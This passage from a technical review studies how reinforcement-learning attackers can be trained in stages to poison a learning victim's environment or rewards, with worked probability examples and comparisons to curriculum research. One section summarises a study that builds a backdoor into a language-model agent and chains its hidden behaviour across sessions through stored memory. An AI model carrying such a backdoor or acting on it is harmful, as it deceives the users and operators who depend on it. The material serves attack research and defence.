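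Whether an agent can learn a large task also depends on the learning algorithm. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024) compared three algorithms on three kinds of simulated break-in. Q-learning could handle 24 variants of one kind but failed on the other two. DQN, which uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table, failed on all three. A3C, which trains several copies of an agent in parallel, solved all 72 variants of the three kinds together and also coped with variants it hadn't met. The comparison covered more than 4,000 agents with different settings, so the failures were probably not just due to careless tuning. If an agent fails at a large task, a different algorithm may help as much as a curriculum would.

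The grid attacker sets all its numbers at once instead of picking an action from a list. Even if each cell could only go up, go down or stay as it is, there would be about $8 \times 10^{11}$ possible actions on the small grid and $10^{1193}$ on the large one. The attacker doesn't have to try them all, because its network can learn which direction to push each number in. But it receives one score for the whole set, so on the large grid the effect of a useful change in one cell is hard to separate from the effects of the other 2,499.

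### A more demanding target

A target behaviour can get harder while the environment and the actions stay the same, for example by covering more cells. If the victim's preferred move in each cell were random, it would match the attacker's choice in all of six given cells one time in 4,096. For 12 cells, the chance is one in 17 million.

Target states can also interfere with one another. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack by hand that deals with one target state at a time and never undoes a target action the victim has already learned. Those learned actions may lead the victim away from the next target state, so that it gets there only by making a random exploratory move in the right direction. On a grid with four moves, a victim that explores 10% of the time makes any particular exploratory move one time in 40, so their upper limit on the cost of the attack contains a term that grows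 40-fold with each additional target state. This is a worst case, and the attack did far better in their experiments.

If the target is bad for the victim, the attacker also has to make the victim's better options worse. Suppose that the shortest path to the goal has five steps and the target path has 15. The victim loses a point per step, so it loses ten more points on the target path. If a failed step leaves the victim where it was, and each step on the short path succeeds one time in three, that path also takes 15 steps on average. The attacker has to make steps on the short path succeed even less often than that, while keeping the target path almost free of failures.

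The attacker also has to block shortcuts. A four-by-four grid has 24 pairs of neighbouring cells. A 15-step path uses 15 of these, and the victim might leave the path at any of the other nine, in some cases to get ahead faster. Raising a cell to block one shortcut also changes how easily the victim can move between that cell and its other neighbours, some of which are on the path. So an attacker may not be able to learn the parts of a path separately and then simply combine them.

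For attackers that tamper with rewards, Zhang and colleagues worked out how much power a costly target requires. Let $g$ be the most that the victim would lose in any one target state, in expected return, by taking the target action instead of its best action. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change that the attacker can make to a single reward, and $\gamma$ the victim's discount factor. Then

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, g \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no attack can work}, \qquad \Delta > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\, g \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some attack works}$$

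In a corridor of five states with $\gamma = 0.9$, the two limits were 0.0069 and 0.132. The theory doesn't determine whether attacks succeed between these limits, but in experiments they still succeeded at 0.1. Both limits are proportional to $g$, so they double if the target makes the victim lose twice as much reward.

When the victim ends up on the right path after a long attack, it is also hard to tell which changes helped. Over 15 steps, the attacker chooses 375 numbers on the 5 by 5 grid and 37,500 on the 50 by 50 grid. The sawtooth pattern in accuracy makes this harder, because even a useful change can look harmful at first.

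### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards

A thief trying to open a combination lock with four dials of ten digits each may need 10,000 tries if the lock gives no sign until it opens. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough.

An attacker with an all-or-nothing reward receives it only when the victim takes the target action in every target state. Partial success earns nothing, so training may begin with a cold start, as it did when Yin and colleagues trained directly against their hardest models.

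A graded reward, such as attack accuracy, gives credit for partial success, but the attacker may get stuck there in a local optimum. For example, the hills that produce the first nine target actions might prevent the last three. The attacker would then have to flatten some of those hills and accept a lower score for a while, which a learner that keeps seeking small improvements won't do.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, observed both kinds of failure in the same maze, with agents that were not attackers. They compared these two rewards:

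$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \leq \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \leq \delta \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the agent's final position and the goal, and $\delta$ is how close it has to get. With the graded reward $\tilde{r}$, the agents learned to use a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. With the all-or-nothing reward $r$, the researchers tried several methods designed for sparse rewards. One method relabels failed attempts as successful attempts to reach wherever the agent ended up, and agents trained this way reached the goal in one run out of five. Another gives agents a bonus for exploring unfamiliar places, and those agents never reached the goal.

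Trott and colleagues avoided the problem without a curriculum. They ran attempts in pairs and changed the graded reward so that each attempt also earned reward for ending far from the other. If both ended in the same corridor, neither earned much, so the reward no longer drew agents there. With this reward, the agents found the goal in all five runs.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments provide similar evidence about attackers. They began with an all-or-nothing measure, found it too hard to optimise and replaced it with a graded one. For a target with one action $a^*_s$ in each target state $s$, the attacker tries to minimise

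$$\rho = \sum_{s \in S^*} \Big[ \max_{a \neq a^*_s} Q(s,a) - Q(s, a^*_s) + \eta \Big]_+$$

$Q$ is the victim's table of estimates, $\eta$ is a small margin, and the brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero. Each term measures how far the target action's estimate is from exceeding the others by that margin. This is a finer measure than attack accuracy, which doesn't change until the target action overtakes the others.

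Even with this reward, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm never got the victim to take all the target actions, either in corridors of 6 and 12 states or with two different targets on a 10 by 10 grid. It controlled the victim's actions only in target states that the victim visited often. Zhang and colleagues suspect poor exploration, which makes sense because the victim's estimates for a target state never change if it never visits that state. The state then adds the same amount to $\rho$ whatever the attacker does, so the graded reward is no more useful there than an all-or-nothing one.

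When the researchers let the algorithm learn corrections to their hand-designed attack, the combined attack succeeded with every target. On the harder of the two grid targets, it took about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-designed attack alone. So the algorithm could learn a good attack once the hand-designed one had brought the victim to the right places. An early stage of a curriculum might do the same, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train their attacker in stages.

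### Waiting for the victim to learn

When the victim is learning, each attack step may require a whole round of victim training. For TEPA, about 20,000 episodes of up to 15 steps come to

$$20{,}000 \times 15 = 300{,}000$$

rounds at most. If each round took one second, that would be about three and a half days. Training with four random seeds, as Bector and colleagues did for their own method, would then take two weeks on a single machine that ran them one after another.

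Larger environments also make each round longer. Bector and colleagues gave the victim 80 trips per round because that was enough to learn the best route on the original ground. Eighty trips by the shortest route from corner to corner take 640 steps on the 5 by 5 grid and 7,840 on the 50 by 50 grid. The victim would probably need many more than 80 trips to discover the 98-step route on the larger grid.

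The victim's behaviour also changes during the attack. A hill raised early may divert a victim that is still trying out routes, but the same change may have little effect ten rounds later, when the victim has settled on a path that avoids the hill. Bector and colleagues reduced this difficulty somewhat by starting every victim in training from the same random initialisation.

The attacker has to judge all this from its record of the victim's last actions, and on a large grid many entries would be blank or long out of date. Two victims with identical records may respond differently to the same hill, because one has a strong preference and the other was close to switching. The attacker can't distinguish this difference from chance, so it needs more practice attacks to average it out.

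### Adversaries that design environments

Researchers who weren't trying to attack anything have run into many of the same difficulties. PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains an adversary to design environments in which another agent, the protagonist, can learn to handle a wide range of situations. An adversary that simply tried to make the protagonist fail could build mazes with no way out. PAIRED therefore adds another learner, the antagonist, and rewards the adversary for the difference in their returns:

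$$\text{regret} = V(\text{antagonist}) - V(\text{protagonist})$$

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Its reward depends on agents that are still learning, as in environment poisoning, but this adversary has no target behaviour.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) investigated why PAIRED does worse in practice than in theory. In the paper's mazes, the adversary has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and both agents it depends on keep changing. The adversary often settled too early on a narrow range of designs. In one set of experiments, its mazes had fewer and fewer walls as training went on.

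In a car-racing simulation, the adversary found tracks early in training that the protagonist drove badly and the antagonist drove well. It was rewarded for this gap, and kept earning the reward even as its tracks became very simple. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both had the same learning algorithm and had trained on the same tracks. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that a bad sequence of early tasks can leave an agent unable to learn anything. This risk applies to any curriculum, including one for an attacker.

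They then tried to repair PAIRED and tested the protagonists on 12 new mazes, with five random seeds per method. The original protagonists solved 24% of the mazes on average. A bonus for trying varied actions raised this to 45%, and also requiring the protagonist to imitate the antagonist raised it to 59%. Imitation without the bonus lowered the average from 24% to 18%. Robust PLR, a rival method that selects useful mazes from randomly generated ones instead of training an adversary, reached 64%.

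These percentages measure how well the protagonist learned, so they are only indirect evidence about the adversary. All three agents received the bonus, so some of the gain may have come from the protagonist exploring better. Still, PAIRED's adversary had to handle a large design space, late rewards and changing learners, and it had difficulty in a setting quite different from the hilly grid.

### What a curriculum cannot remove

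A curriculum may help with cold starts and local optima, but other difficulties remain whatever the order of the stages.

Training can't help an attacker that lacks the power to impose its target. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, $g$ depends on the target state that takes the most power to impose. An attacker could therefore succeed at every early stage, then fail permanently once the target includes that state. To an observer, this would look much like an attacker that needs more training.

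Even with a curriculum, each attack step against a learning victim requires a round of victim training, so the curriculum saves time only if it reduces the total number of rounds, including those in the early stages. The attacker still has an incomplete view of the victim. The final stage also has as many states and actions as it would without a curriculum, unless the attacker can group them, for example by choosing a type of action first and the details afterwards.

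Some tasks may offer no useful partial success, so practising on a smaller version may not make the larger one easier to search. For example, someone who has practised on a two-dial combination lock that gives no feedback until it opens still faces all 10,000 combinations on a four-dial one. Zennaro and Erdődi (2020), in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, trained agents on simplified hacking exercises and concluded that the main obstacle is discovering how the target system is structured, especially when the agent gets little information about it. They argue that such problems may be solvable in practice only if the agent starts with some prior knowledge.

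## Splitting a target behaviour and ordering its parts

Splitting a target behaviour helps only if each part is easier to learn than the whole and learning one part helps the attacker learn the rest. Opening a two-dial lock, for example, doesn't help someone learn to open a four-dial one.

An attacker can split a target behaviour within a single attack, imposing it on the victim piece by piece. Researchers can also split the target across the attacker's training, so that it practises whole attacks with small targets before trying larger ones. Each practice attack starts with a new victim and an unaltered environment, and only the attacker's skill carries over between stages. This second approach is a curriculum for the attacker, but the evidence below comes from an attack that researchers divided by hand, from agents that defend networks or play games, and from language models that learned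 all the parts of an attack at once.

### Growing sets, path segments and intermediate behaviours

The simplest method starts with a few target states and adds more at each of $K$ stages:

$$S^*_1 \subset S^*_2 \subset \cdots \subset S^*_K = S^*$$

In stage $k$, the attacker's reward depends only on what the victim does in $S^*_k$, and the partial target policy leaves the victim free everywhere else. The attacker's observations and actions keep the same form in every stage. With 12 target states, the stages might cover 3, 6, 9 and then all 12. If the victim's preferred moves were random, they would match the first three target actions one time in 64, compared with one time in 17 million for all 12. This method suits largely unrelated target states, such as scattered street corners where the walker should turn left.

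A gentler version follows from a definition by Zhang and colleagues, who let the attacker accept several actions in the same state. Let $\pi^\dagger(s)$ be the set of acceptable actions in state $s$. If it contains every action, the attacker doesn't care what happens there. A curriculum could start with large sets and shrink them:

$$\pi^\dagger_1(s) \supseteq \pi^\dagger_2(s) \supseteq \cdots \supseteq \pi^\dagger_K(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

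For example, an early stage might accept north or east, and a later one only north. With six target states and two acceptable moves out of four in each, random preferences would satisfy the early stage one time in 64, compared with one time in 4,096 for the later stage. Zhang and colleagues did not use their definition this way.

If the target is a path, it is natural to cut it into consecutive segments. Let the path visit cells $c_0, c_1, \ldots, c_L$, and cut it at positions $0 = \ell_0 < \ell_1 < \cdots < \ell_K = L$. The attacker can learn the segments forwards or backwards, and the cells it has to control in stage $k$ are

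$$F_k = \{c_0, \ldots, c_{\ell_k - 1}\} \;\text{(forwards)}, \qquad B_k = \{c_{\ell_{K-k}}, \ldots, c_{L-1}\} \;\text{(backwards)}$$

For a 15-step path split into three equal segments, $F_1$ covers the first five moves and $B_1$ the last five. These stages are also growing sets of target states, but here a stage succeeds only if the victim moves through the cells in order.

Forward learning suits a victim that always starts from the same place. The victim reaches each new segment through the earlier ones, so the attacker practises in situations that will occur in the full attack. Backward learning suits tasks in which the reward comes only at the end. In 1996, the roboticist Minoru Asada and colleagues taught a robot to shoot a ball into a goal by starting it near the goal and then moving the start farther away. An attacker that can only reshape the ground can't place the victim partway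 along a path, so backward learning needs a simulator that lets researchers choose where trips begin.

The remaining method uses a series of complete behaviours that lead from what the victim does by default, $\pi^{(0)}$, to the target $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^{(0)}, \pi^{(1)}, \ldots, \pi^{(K)} = \pi^*, \qquad d\big(\pi^{(k-1)}, \pi^{(k)}\big) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $d$ could be the share of states in which two policies choose different actions, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the behaviour may change between stages. Suppose the victim's default route has five steps and the target route has 15. On a grid, if one route between two cells has an odd length, all routes between them do, so the stages could be routes of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 steps.

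Intermediate behaviours suit targets that are bad for the victim, like those of Bector and colleagues. The victim loses only two more points at each stage and still reaches its goal. But a nine-step route may have little in common with a seven-step one, so the attacker may have to abandon part of what it has learned. This never happens with growing sets, because a victim that satisfies a later stage also satisfies all the earlier ones.

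### A worked example with three segments

Take a target path with three segments and an attacker that receives a reward only if the victim completes everything the current stage requires. Suppose that an untrained attacker gets the victim through any given segment with probability $p = 0.05$, independently of the others. If it trains on the whole path from the start, it succeeds with probability

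$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or once in 8,000 episodes on average. That is only an average. The chance of no success at all in the first 8,000 episodes is about 37%, and it takes about 24,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of at least one.

Now let the attacker learn the segments in stages. If it repeats every learned segment perfectly, it needs 20 episodes on average for its first success in each stage, 60 in total. If it repeats each learned segment with probability $q = 0.9$, the later stages take slightly longer:

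$$\frac{1}{0.05} + \frac{1}{0.05 \times 0.9} + \frac{1}{0.05 \times 0.9^2} \approx 20 + 22.2 + 24.7 \approx 67$$

An episode on the hilly grid can contain 1,200 trips by the victim. If every episode did, a first success would take about 80,000 trips instead of 9.6 million.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of segments. With ten segments, direct training would take about $10^{13}$ episodes to reach its first success, and staged training with $q = 0.9$ would take about 336. Poor retention reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. With $q = 0.5$, the three-segment curriculum still needs only 140 episodes. Exploration is one reason $q$ might be low. An attacker that explores wrongly at 10% of its choices will get through a segment of five choices only 59% of the time, even if it has learned the segment perfectly.

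These figures leave out the practice after each first success, which is most of the training. The attacker seldom learns a segment from one success, and may need hundreds or thousands of episodes to repeat it reliably. If each stage took 2,650 episodes of practice after its first success, the curriculum would last about as long as the 8,000-episode wait. Direct training would also need practice after its first success, so the curriculum might still finish sooner. The example also assumes that the segments are independent, but on real ground, a hill that helps with one segment may help or hinder the next.

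A graded reward could remove the cold start without any stages. If the attacker were rewarded for each completed segment, it would earn a reward in about one episode in seven from the start ($1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$). A curriculum is therefore easiest to justify when partial success is hard to measure, or when a graded reward leads the attacker into a local optimum, as may have happened with TEPA.

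### Choosing the order

There are about 479 million orders in which to add 12 target states one at a time. That is too many to try, so the order has to come from a rule, and a bad rule can make the target impossible to reach.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a victim walks along a corridor of five states with its goal at the right-hand end. The attacker tampers with rewards to make the victim walk left into the wall in the leftmost state and walk right everywhere else. Suppose the victim never explores. If the attacker first teaches it to walk right from the second state, the victim will always turn back there and never reach the leftmost state, where it still has to learn to walk left. The attack also fails if the attacker imposes the full target at once, because the target itself leads the victim away from the leftmost state.

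Their own attack avoids this by starting with the target state farthest from the victim's starting point and working back. While it deals with the $i$-th target state, it steers the victim with a temporary policy:

$$\nu_i(s) = \begin{cases} \pi^\dagger(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is one of the first } i \text{ target states} \\ \text{the quickest way to target state } i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

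In the corridor, the attacker first teaches the victim to walk left all the way to the wall. Most of that behaviour contradicts the final target, and the attacker replaces it later. Most of the attacker's work is getting the victim to a state, because teaching it an action there takes few visits. Without exploration, it takes at most three visits if the victim has four possible actions, and only one if it has two.

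In 1,000 trials on the corridor, this attack took about 30 steps on average to impose the target. An attack that changed the rewards in a fixed way, aiming at every target state from the start, took about 9,430. The order doesn't explain all of this difference, because the ordered attack could also see the victim's table of estimates and change each reward by up to 1, compared with 0.2 for the fixed attack.

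Starting with the farthest state isn't always the best choice. Both targets that Zhang and colleagues tried on the 10 by 10 grid form a chain, in which each target action takes the victim to the next target state. For the first target, the farthest state is also the start of the chain, so a victim that arrives there passes through all the others. For the second, the farthest state is in the middle of the chain, and the victim has to come back for the earlier states. Learned corrections halved the length of the hand-designed attack on the second target but made little difference on the first, where the order was already good. So a learning attacker may be able to compensate for an inefficient order if that order lets the victim reach every target state.

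All of this concerns the order in which a victim learns the parts of a target during one attack. An attacker in training might do best with a different order. For example, it might begin with the states nearest the victim's starting point, because the victim visits them most and the effects of the attacker's changes appear there soonest.

### Deciding when to move on

A curriculum also needs a rule for when to promote the attacker to the next stage. The simplest rule gives every stage a fixed number of episodes. It requires no testing, but it wastes time on easy stages and may cut hard ones short.

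A success threshold adapts to the attacker. Let $\hat{p}_k$ be its measured success rate in stage $k$. A rule with separate thresholds for promotion and demotion is

$$k \leftarrow \begin{cases} k+1 & \text{if } \hat{p}_k \geq \theta_{\text{up}} \\ k-1 & \text{if } \hat{p}_k < \theta_{\text{down}} \\ k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Repeated testing makes a weak attacker more likely to pass by luck. Suppose promotion requires 90% success in a test of 20 attacks. An attacker with a true success rate of 70% has only a 3.5% chance of passing one test, but if it takes the test 20 times during training, its chance of passing at least once is about 51%. Requiring two passes in a row reduces that chance to about 2%.

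The test for moving to the next stage should cover the earlier segments as well as the new one. An attacker that only has to reach 90% on each new segment may complete a three-segment path 73% of the time and a ten-segment path 35% of the time. Before a stage begins, researchers can also check whether the attacker ever succeeds at it, since a stage with no successes is another cold start.

Instead of fixing the order and the thresholds in advance, a second learner can choose each stage. Narvekar (2018), in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, written with Peter Stone, treats this choice as a Markov decision process of its own. A state is what the agent currently knows, which the parameters $\theta$ of its value estimates represent. An action is the next task $m$ to train on, and the reward is

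$$r^C(\theta, m) = -\,(\text{time the agent needs to learn } m, \text{ starting from } \theta)$$

The process ends when the agent reaches a set score on the final task. A policy that maximises total reward is therefore the fastest curriculum, and it can respond to what the agent has learned so far.

In one experiment, agents had to pick up a key and open a lock in a 10 by 10 room with a pit. The ten easier tasks included a smaller room with only a key and another with only a lock, so the behaviour was split into parts, although the agents were not attackers. Over 500 runs, agents reached the required score sooner with the learned curricula than with direct training. The learned curricula did about as well as those from an earlier method, which also needed descriptions of the tasks. The final task already rewarded agents separately for the key and the lock, so the experiment shows that a curriculum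 can save time but not that it can overcome a cold start.

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the learned curricula again beat direct training. The agents could also train for just five episodes at a time, because the curriculum policy could send them back to a task later. This removes the need for a threshold at each stage.

The drawback is that learning the curriculum policy can take much more experience than learning the final task from scratch, as Narvekar acknowledges. Every attempt at a curriculum requires training an agent from the beginning. For a training-time attacker, this would add a third loop around the existing two. If training one attacker takes 24 million trips by the victim, 100 attempts would take 2.4 billion. A curriculum policy might justify this if many attackers could use it, but Narvekar trained a separate one for each kind of agent.

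In 2017, Tambet Matiisen and colleagues proposed a rule that takes less compute. It picks the task on which the agent's score is changing fastest, whether up or down. A falling score means that the agent is forgetting the task, so the rule selects that task for more practice. An attacker's curriculum could use the same rule to keep the attacker from forgetting sub-behaviours it learned earlier.

### A network-defence curriculum with 43 goals

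The most detailed recent account of a curriculum built from sub-behaviours is about defenders. In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents to protect simulated computer networks from intruders. The intruders followed set strategies, such as stealing data or encrypting files for ransom.

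The researchers wrote 43 goals in four tiers. The first tier's only goal is to take any action at all when an intruder is active. The second contains 20 goals built from five defensive actions, such as isolating a suspicious machine or moving it to a decoy network. Each action comes in four versions: one with no penalties, one that penalises unnecessary actions, one that penalises disruption to the network's users, and one that penalises both. The third tier repeats these 20 goals but also requires that the intruder never compromise a real machine. The last tier has two goals, both of which require the defender to trick the intruder into believing it has succeeded.

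Each goal yields a reward at the end of an episode:

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-x^2} + \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if the defender met the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the penalty. A defender that meets its goal without any penalty earns 1. One that fails without any penalty earns 0.5, so an average reward has to be well above 0.5 before it means much.

With the tiers ordered from easiest to hardest, the defenders earned 0.75 on average, and intruders compromised a real machine in 10% of cases. With the order reversed, the defenders failed to get through the curriculum. The reverse curriculum started with the hardest goals, and a defender that can't pass the first stage never reaches the others, so it was in much the same position as a defender trained directly on a hard goal. The failure therefore fits a cold start, and we can't infer from it whether a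 milder reshuffling of the tiers would have done any harm.

Two other comparisons are more informative. Training on several versions of a goal in ascending order of difficulty gave an average reward 26% higher than training only on the hardest version. The second comparison concerns tiers of goals. Second-tier goals only require the defender to learn to use an action, while third-tier goals require it to use that action to some effect. Curricula that contained both gave an average reward 15% higher than curricula that didn't separate the two skills. An attacker's curriculum could make the same distinction, for example by rewarding the attacker first for changing the victim's route at all and later for changing it to the intended one.

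The researchers also compared fixed task selection, in which a defender trained throughout on a task like the final one, with dynamic task selection, which made tasks harder when the defender's average score reached a threshold and easier when it fell below a threshold. After 5 million training steps, they tested both kinds of defender on networks of 200 machines. The dynamically trained defenders were better at stopping attacks on the hardest tasks, but those trained on a fixed task provided better service when nobody was attacking. The tasks could differ in network size, the number of machines already compromised and the intruder's strategy as well as in their goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the goal.

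They then tried choosing tasks at random, and changing them in small steps regardless of difficulty. Defenders whose tasks changed in small steps earned the highest average reward, but on easier tasks. Those whose tasks got harder had mastered larger networks by the end of training. Average reward during training is a poor way to compare curricula, because keeping the tasks easy can raise it.

Molina-Markham and colleagues also warn against starting with unusual opponents. Some of their defenders began with an intruder that did nothing. The best response was to do nothing as well, and the habits they formed did not work against normal intruders. The curriculum repeatedly promoted these defenders, then demoted them when they failed against the first active intruder. Mixing idle intruders with active ones throughout training improved the average reward by 10 to 15%. A training-time attacker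 could have the same problem, because it would learn to leave the ground unchanged if its first victims already happened to take the target actions.

### Parts built separately and joined through memory

In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) split an attack into parts without using a curriculum. They implanted a backdoor in a language model that works as an agent, using tools to carry out a user's tasks. The hidden behaviour extends over several sessions because the tools it needs are not always available together. Each session starts with a blank conversation, but the agent keeps a memory between sessions.

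The researchers described the attack as a state machine, in which the current state and the available tools determine what the agent does and which state follows. They built a separate set of training examples for each transition, specifying the stored state from which the agent should continue. They then trained one model on all the sets mixed with harmless examples. When the agent runs, it records its progress in memory, and the record left by one part prompts the next.

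In tests over five sessions, four models completed the whole sequence correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of cases on average. Success depended heavily on the structure of the sequence. It was 97% or higher when the agent only had to notice three conditions, in any order, but ranged from 26% to 91% when the agent sometimes had to go back and repeat an earlier part.

Dai and colleagues also removed the examples for one part at a time. The model then failed at that part in every test. The other parts mostly kept working, with drops of at most 17 percentage points, so the parts were largely separable.

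A model that performs each part well alone can still be unreliable at the whole sequence. The weakest model succeeded at individual parts between 95% and 100% of the time when the researchers set up the correct starting state. If failures were independent, it would have completed the sequence about 88% of the time, but it did so only 71.7% of the time. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the researchers sampled the model's outputs in the two tests. Another likely cause is that, in a full run, each part has to work with whatever the previous part wrote to memory.

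These experiments show that a model can learn the parts of an attack from separate examples and then combine them. They don't show that it helps to learn one part before another, because the model learned them all at the same time. It also learned from prepared examples instead of by trial and error, so there was no cold start.

### When the parts don't fit together

Parts can conflict. Let $U(A)$ be the set of all landscapes on which the victim settles on the target actions in every state of a set $A$. To control two sets of states at once, the attacker needs a landscape that works for both:

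$$U(A \cup B) = U(A) \cap U(B)$$

This intersection may be empty even if the attacker can control $A$ alone and $B$ alone. This can happen, for example, when a cell that the first segment has to cross offers a shortcut past the third.

Patrick MacAlpine and Peter Stone faced a similar problem in 2018 when training simulated football robots to perform 19 behaviours. A robot that learned only to walk fast in a straight line could become unstable when it had to turn or kick, so they trained related skills together in overlapping groups. An attacker's curriculum could similarly reward the old and new segments together from the second stage on.

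An early part can also block a later one. If an attacker on the hilly grid builds a hill three units high for the first segment and then has to remove it for the second, it has wasted six of its 15 changes. Each new practice attack starts on untouched ground, so the hill disappears, but an attacker with a warm start still tends to build it and may seldom try an attack without it.

Finally, a victim that is still learning may unlearn an earlier part while the attacker works on the next. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the victims updated their estimates with a learning rate of 0.9, so each new estimate was 10% old value and 90% new experience. If tampering has raised an estimate by 1 point, one visit without tampering cuts the excess to 0.1, and a second cuts it to 0.01. At every step, their attack goes through its list of target states and works on the first one where the victim's preferred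 action is not the one the attacker wants, so it returns to an early part as soon as the victim unlearns it.

That safeguard requires access to the victim's table. A black-box attacker has to infer from the victim's movements that the victim has slipped back, and may notice late. Changes to the ground persist, so the victim still has a reason to follow the earlier segment until the attacker alters the ground again. But an attacker rewarded only for the newest segment has no incentive to protect the earlier ones. Growing sets of target states avoid this problem because attack accuracy in each stage includes all the earlier states.

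### No direct test for training-time attackers

Bector's thesis does not test a curriculum of sub-behaviours. Its methods for larger environments simplify the victim's states and the attacker's actions but do not split the target behaviour. No later work appears to have tested such a curriculum on a training-time attacker either.

A useful test could reuse the 15-step path on the hilly grid. One group of attackers would train on growing sets of target states and another on the full target, with victims making the same total number of trips in each group. A third group would train on the same sets in random order, to check whether any benefit comes from the order or just from the variety of targets. If each attacker needed 24 million trips, as TEPA may have, three groups with four random seeds each would take 288 million.

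## Carrying learned skills from one stage to the next

In the three-segment example, we assumed the attacker could repeat a learned segment 90% of the time. Whether a real attacker can do this depends on what researchers carry over from one stage to the next and how later training changes it.

Most of the evidence comes from agents that are not attackers, such as robot arms and a simulated football team. Two attackers described below also use learned skills, but they choose among skills they learned separately.

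### What can carry over

A warm start carries over the attacker's whole policy network, which training continues to adjust. The network's inputs and outputs have to keep the same form, but when an early stage has fewer inputs, researchers can set the missing ones to zero. The tasks can look very different. Narvekar and colleagues describe a study of simulated dressing in which researchers trained a sphere to move through a funnel, then used the same policy to move an arm through a garment. The main risks are that the old policy keeps the attacker from trying anything new, or that training overwrites a skill the attacker still needs.

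The attacker's value estimates can also carry over. They guide it towards promising situations from the first episode of the new stage, and training then corrects them. But they were learned from the old reward, so they may be too high at first. Suppose the attacker has learned to control the victim in all three target states of the first stage, for an accuracy of 1. If the second stage adds three target states where the victim doesn't yet do what the attacker wants, the accuracy in the same situation is only 0.5. Until the critic adjusts, it will steer the policy towards situations whose value it overestimates.

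Stored experience consists of records of what the attacker saw and did, what reward it got and what happened next. Some algorithms, including DDPG, can learn from old records, while others, such as the widely used PPO, need fresh experience from the current policy. For an attacker on the hilly grid, old records could be especially valuable because each one may have required 80 trips by the victim. If only the target behaviour changes between stages, the victim still responds the same way to a given change in the ground, so researchers who kept the record of the victim's behaviour could recalculate the old rewards for the new target without any new trips. If the victim's learning algorithm changes, the old records may be misleading.

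Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, shared stored experience between parts of an attacker. The attacker controls one team against another and can see only some of its opponents. They trained a separate sub-policy for each number of visible victims, so an attack on two victims has three sub-policies, for zero, one or two visible. Because some of these cases are rare and provide too little training, each sub-policy also received some of the experience from similar cases. The finished attacker, which switches between sub-policies by a fixed rule, outperformed an earlier method used as a baseline. This was a destructive attack on fixed victims, and the sub-policies were trained in parallel rather than in stages.

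A shaped reward carries over advice about where to go. The attacker starts the new stage with an untrained policy, but earns a bonus for moving towards situations that were valuable in the previous stage. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the value of situation $x$ according to the earlier stage. The new reward is

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

Over an attack of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

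$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

because all the terms in between cancel. If we set $\Phi$ to zero at the end of an attack, only $-\Phi(x_0)$ remains, and the attacker can't influence its starting situation. The bonus therefore changes how quickly the attacker learns but not which strategy is best. A simpler bonus, such as 0.1 points whenever the victim enters the first segment, lacks this guarantee, since the attacker could collect it repeatedly by making the victim go in and out. Even a safe bonus can waste time if the earlier stage valued the wrong situations.

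Finally, the attacker can keep whole skills and learn a higher-level policy that decides when to use each one. Training may update the higher-level policy alone or the skills too. A skill that worked in its own stage may work poorly in the full task. Narvekar and colleagues report one solution, a Minecraft agent that could choose either a learned skill or an elementary action at every decision and so work around a skill's flaws.

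### From football drills to the full game

*Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simulated footballers learn a full game faster if they first practise parts of it. The researchers trained four pairs of defenders on defence drills and four pairs of forwards on attack drills. They then combined each pair of defenders with each pair of forwards to make 16 teams, and continued training each team in the full game against opponents that followed fixed rules. A team earned 1 point for scoring and lost 1 for conceding, and an episode ended after a goal or 1,024 time steps.

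The comparison teams trained from scratch on the full game with one of three algorithms. In IPPO, each player learns independently using PPO. MAPPO adapts PPO for teams, and QMIX learns how to combine the players' individual value estimates into one for the team. The teams that had done drills used IPPO throughout. They learned to play well in far fewer time steps than any of the comparison teams, even counting the steps spent on drills. The paper shows this in learning curves that cover about 140 million steps, but it gives no figure for the reduction.

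The comparison with IPPO is the most informative because the algorithm was the same. According to an appendix in the paper's 2023 preprint, the algorithm's settings were also the same, but the researchers had chosen them by testing on the attack drills, which may have favoured the teams that trained on drills. They lacked the resources to tune MAPPO and QMIX for football.

Another experiment used a cooking game in which two agents must pass a tomato across a counter, chop it, put it on a plate, pass it back and serve it. The agents get no reward until the tomato has been passed and chopped. IPPO and MAPPO learned nothing from scratch in any of their 16 runs, while agents that had practised parts of the recipe did learn. This is good evidence that splitting a task can overcome a cold start. However, QMIX did even better without that practice, so the cold start depended on the algorithm.

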